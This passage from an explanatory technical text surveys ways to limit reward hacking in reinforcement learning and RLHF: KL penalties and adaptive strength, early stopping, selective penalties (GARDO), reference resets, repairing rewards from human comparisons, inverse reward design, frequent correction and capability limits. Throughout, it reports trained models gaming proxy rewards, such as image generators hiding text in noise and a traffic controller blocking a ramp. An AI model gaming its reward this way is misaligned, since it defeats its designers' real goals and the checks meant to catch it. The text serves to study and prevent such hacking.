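She could train a model at each of several strengths and have experts judge a small sample of each model's answers. In the earlier example with three responses, the policy at β = 2 gives the hack 7% of the time and earns 0.33 less true reward than the reference. With about 120 judgements of each policy, this gap is twice its standard error. The policy at β = 6 beats the reference by less than 0.02, and measuring that gap with the same relative precision takes about 10,000 judgements of each policy. A small evaluation can therefore rule out strengths that lead to frequent hacking, but it can't find the best of the rest. It also misses hacks that are too rare to appear in the sample or too subtle for the experts to notice. If she compares many strengths, the highest score will on average overestimate that model's true reward, so she needs fresh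 judgements of the model she chooses.

Another option is to choose how far the model may move and let the training program adjust β. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, the program changes β after each update by the rule

new β = β × (1 + 0.1·e), where e = (KL divergence − target)/target,

with e limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 and the divergence reaches 12, β rises by 2%. The designer still has to choose the target. A KL target also ignores what kind of behaviour makes up the difference. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the better answer has a KL divergence of about 1.2, and so does one that hacks 26% of the time and otherwise answers like the reference. Their true rewards are 2 and −0.3. Training on the proxy favours the hacking policy, whose proxy reward is 3.5 instead of 2.

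Early stopping needs only one training run. The designer saves copies of the model along the way, evaluates them, and keeps the last one before performance falls. But she can't reuse the stopping time in later runs. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated an RLHF experiment with three different starting models and reward models, their stopping rule ended the KL-penalized runs after 20, 30 and 41 minutes. Hacking can also begin abruptly between two evaluations.

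In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that doesn't need trusted evaluations. The rule uses the same kind of geometry as Liu, Sun and Zheng's worst-case bound, but applies it to each step of training.

1. Treat the proxy, the true reward and the latest change in the occupancy measure as arrows. A change raises the true reward if it makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward's arrow.
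2. Early in training, the policy can move almost directly along the proxy. Later, it reaches the limits of what the environment allows and has to move at a wider angle.
3. If the proxy and the true reward are at most θ apart, a step can't lower the true reward as long as its angle with the proxy is below 90° − θ. Training stops when the angle reaches that limit.

For θ = 37°, training stops when a step gains less than 60% of the proxy reward that an equally long step directly along the proxy would gain. But the designer needs an upper limit on θ, and θ depends on the true reward. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can also stop training while the true reward is still rising. Setting the penalty strength from an estimated correlation r, with λ = σ·√(1 − r²), has a similar weakness, since one unnoticed hack can make the estimate of r much too high.

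### Penalising only suspicious outputs

A uniform penalty holds back good answers along with hacks, whatever its strength. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the KL penalty only to outputs whose proxy scores look suspicious. They train image generators, and one of their proxies measures how accurately a program can read the text in an image. A model trained on this proxy alone learned to produce readable text in noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

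To find suspicious images, GARDO compares each image with the rest of its batch:

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the proxy − average share it beats on two other reward models.

One of the other two reward models predicts how attractive an image is, and the second predicts whether people would prefer it. An image that beats 90% of the batch on readable text but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores has a suspicion of 0.65. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has a suspicion of 0.10. Only the most suspicious images, about 10%, receive the penalty.

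The method also replaces the reference with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if it doesn't. It gives more weight to above-average images that look unlike the others for the same prompt, which encourages variety.

He and colleagues compared this with a uniform KL penalty on two image-generation tasks, writing text and drawing the right objects in the right arrangement. The table shows the proxy score, the score from a human-preference model not used in training, and image diversity. The rows without a penalty show the less hacked of two versions.

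| Task and method | Proxy score | Separate preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text, uniform penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Objects, before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects, uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
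| Objects, GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Objects, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO's selective penalty reached the same proxy scores as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. The uniform penalty slowed learning but gave the highest preference scores in both tasks. On the object task, GARDO's preference score fell below the starting model's, so its penalty didn't prevent all the damage. The better result depends on how much the designer values correct objects compared with general image quality, and neither score measures the whole goal.

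GARDO did learn things the starting model could rarely do better than the uniform penalties did. After training on images of one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, up from 1% before training. The rate was 27% with a weak uniform penalty and 9% with a stronger one.

As with ensembles, the selection misses hacks that every reward model overrates. It also depends on comparisons within a batch, and apart from ties, every batch has an average suspicion of zero. This measure therefore can't show that most of a batch has started to hack in the same way. If the program then updates the reference, the hack becomes part of the behaviour that the penalty protects.

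### What protection remains after many resets?

In 2025, in work on training language models to reason, Mingjie Liu and colleagues proposed resetting the reference policy during training to keep the KL penalty from outweighing the reward in the later stages. Each reset makes the current policy the new reference, so the penalty falls to zero and the policy can keep changing from there.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that repeated resets have the same effect as a weaker penalty if every round reaches its best policy. Each round multiplies a response's probability under the current reference by exp(r/β). After k rounds, the original reference probability has been multiplied by exp(k·r/β), the same factor as in a single run at strength β/k.

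In the three-response example, one round at β = 6 leaves the hack at 0.4% of responses. Three rounds give the same policy as β = 2, with the hack at 7%, and six rounds give the same policy as β = 1, with the hack at 84%. With enough rounds, the model always hacks, because each round limits how fast the policy changes but nothing limits the total change.

In practice, resets can work better than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They tuned the penalty strength separately with and without resets. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored the trained model's summaries higher than the reference summaries.

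| Model | Ordinary KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to one without resets at β = 0.06. The two reached similar proxy rewards at about the point the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering β in steps to match the theory helped, but less than resets. The advantage therefore seems to come from the path training takes. The gradient rose at the start of each round and later shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. This fits their argument that training in flat regions of the reward reduces hacking.

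The benefit didn't appear in their second RLHF task, which used general instructions. Resets changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest model, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found little improvement when they learned the reward from comparisons in control tasks and moved the reference after every round.

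These results don't show that a model stays safe after many resets. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 includes only seven resets. The program also adopts each new reference automatically, without anyone checking whether the model has begun to hack. A designer could reduce this risk by evaluating the model before each reset and returning to an earlier copy if it has got worse. She should also keep measuring the distance from the original model, because the penalty now covers only the distance since the last reset.

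### Repairing the reward with comparisons

If the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to bad behaviour and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that in this situation no strength is likely to give near-optimal results, so the designer has to change the reward. They add a learned correction g to it:

repaired reward = proxy + g.

The correction starts at zero, and the method repeats four steps.

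1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect some runs from this policy and some from the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair that combines one run from each policy.
4. Fit the correction so that the repaired reward agrees with the answers.

Many different corrections to the proxy can fit the same answers. If the reference's run is better but the proxy ranks it lower, the correction could raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. The method favors lowering it for the worse run, because most reward hacks come from the proxy overrating something. If the original proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method favors leaving both rewards unchanged. Both tendencies weaken as more data accumulates, so the correction can eventually raise rewards too.

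For example, suppose the proxy scores four plans at 10, 2, 4 and 6, and the reference always follows the plan that scores 4. Training first chooses the plan that scores 10. If people prefer the reference's plan, the correction lowers the 10 to below 4, and training moves to the plan that scores 6. If that plan is truly the best, a single comparison is enough to repair the reward. But if the plan that scores 2 is truly the best, training can get stuck on the plan that scores 6. People prefer that plan to the reference's, which agrees with the proxy, so their answers don't prompt another correction.

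Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks, mostly with weaker references. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the reference imitated only a handful of demonstrations. In the tomato grid, it had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. A program simulated people's answers using the true reward, with some random errors.

The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four tasks. These policies also beat those trained with a penalty whose type and strength the researchers had chosen using the true reward. After two corrections, the method beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic. Adding a reference penalty to a repaired reward didn't help in most tasks, probably because the penalty kept the policy near a poor reference.

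The method needed the following numbers of comparisons for two corrections. The last column assumes that each comparison takes a person one minute.

| Task | Comparisons per correction | Comparisons for two corrections | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 361 | 722 | 12 |
| Tomato grid | 361 | 722 | 12 |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 3,042 | 51 |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 | 208 |

Many comparisons involve the same runs. The 361 comparisons in traffic, for instance, come from 19 runs of each policy, so an expert who could score whole runs would have only 38 to assess. However, real people might struggle to judge a whole simulated pandemic in a minute, and mistakes can lower performance. In the tomato grid, a slight increase in random errors had no effect, but performance fell when errors increased enough that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75%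 of the time.

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons was less reliable than starting from the proxy. In the tomato grid, one such reward was learned from 1,800 comparisons in which the better run had visited more tomatoes. It gave points for standing on any tomato's square, so the robot stayed on one square. Starting from the proxy avoided this because the proxy already rewarded the robot for watering new tomatoes.

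Repairing the proxy depends much more on starting with a reasonable proxy than on having a good reference. Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference with an untrained network, because that network's runs still gave people something to compare the hack with. But in the tomato grid, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance when they used an untrained network as the proxy.

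They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that the comparisons are error-free, cover every possible pair of runs, and depend on how far each run falls short of the best behaviour. The simulated comparisons in the experiments don't meet these conditions. A repaired reward is still a proxy. In the insulin task, training on it for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient's health worse. The designer should therefore train for about as long as she did while collecting the comparisons, or collect more.

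### Treating the proxy as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, takes a different approach to repair. It treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. A possible true reward r becomes more likely if the proxy leads to good behaviour, as measured by r, in those situations:

probability of r given the proxy ∝ prior probability of r × probability that someone who wants r would write this proxy.

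Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The proxy gives lava a value of zero only because the designer never considered it, so that zero is no evidence of whether lava's true value is −10, 0 or 10 points per square. A shortcut that crosses three squares of lava and saves 5 points' worth of walking would be worth −25, 5 or 35 points. If the robot plans for the worst case, it goes around the lava.

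The robot is cautious about lava without needing a reference policy or more answers from people, but it would also avoid a harmless new surface that saved time. The method also assumes that the proxy works well in the situations for which the designer wrote it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their tasks don't meet this assumption. For example, when the proxy is average speed, the traffic controller blocks the ramp even on the road for which the designer chose that proxy.

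### How often should the designer correct it?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a proxy that leaves out part of what the designer values. In their model, as in the contractor example, the features that matter compete for limited resources, so optimising the proxy takes resources away from the features it omits. This may raise the true reward at first, but under fairly broad conditions the true reward eventually falls without limit.

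Suppose a city divides two units of effort between roads (a) and parks (b). Its true reward is ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only roads. The city starts with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

| Effort on roads | Effort on parks | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |
| 1.999 | 0.001 | −6.2 |

Half a unit of extra effort on roads gives the best possible result, but going further ruins it because both features are essential. If the true reward were a + b, moving effort between the features would make no difference.

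Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can avoid this outcome by changing the proxy as the system works. In the example, she could reward roads until a reaches 1, then reward parks if roads have gone too far. If the system can move at most 0.1 units of effort between checks, the overshoot lowers the true objective by about 0.01. If it can move 0.9 units, the overshoot can lower it by 1.66. So the stronger the optimisation, the more often she has to check. She has to notice which feature currently needs more effort, but she doesn't have to write down the whole goal in advance. They also consider a system that leaves the omitted features unchanged. That is safer, but here it would prevent any improvement, because extra effort on roads has to come from parks.

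### Limiting capability

Correction may come too late if the system can do great damage before anyone intervenes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply far more information about what she wants than is practical.

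One definition of catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the outcomes of a random policy and of a random reward pursued competently. A robot controlled by a random network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The danger therefore comes from competence, since a weak system can't carry out the harmful plan that its objective favours.

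If the designer can't specify the objective well enough, she can limit the system's capability instead. In the traffic merge, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the ramp. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

However, the right limit on capability is as hard to find as the right penalty strength, because both depend on the true reward. Limiting capability also gives up some of the benefits of a capable system, such as cures that people don't know how to find.

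The theorem applies less directly to the other methods in this section because it assumes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. A reference penalty also scores actions, and repair changes the objective over time. But the point about information still applies to repair. Each comparison between two options supplies at most one bit of information about what the designer wants, so the 12,482 comparisons in the pandemic task supply at most 12,482 bits. This was enough to correct a few mistakes in a reasonable proxy for a simulated task, but a system that acts in the real world could find many more mistakes to exploit.

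### Matching the choice to the conditions

The table lists the choice that each condition favours, unless another condition rules it out. Some combinations leave no good option. For example, if the reference is poor, feedback is expensive and the proxy has serious errors, the designer may do better to delay training until she can improve one of them.

| Factor | Condition | Choice it favours |
|---|---|---|
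| Quality of the reference | Good, and it hardly ever hacks | A reference penalty, erring on the strong side |
| | Poor, but the proxy is reasonable | Repair, with the reference used only for comparisons |
| Where the proxy errs | On outputs that other reward models rate much lower | A selective penalty |
| | On a few kinds of behaviour that people can recognise | Repair |
| | On features it leaves out, which compete with those it includes | Frequent correction, with little training between checks |
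| Cost of feedback | Low | Repair, with new comparisons after each round of training |
| | High | A penalty and early stopping, with the available judgements spent on the outputs that score highest |
| Strength of optimisation | Weak, such as a short run with a small model | Early stopping or a light penalty |
| | Strong, and people can catch mistakes in time | Repeated repair, with an evaluation before any reference reset |
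| | Strong, and mistakes could be irreversible | A limit on capability |
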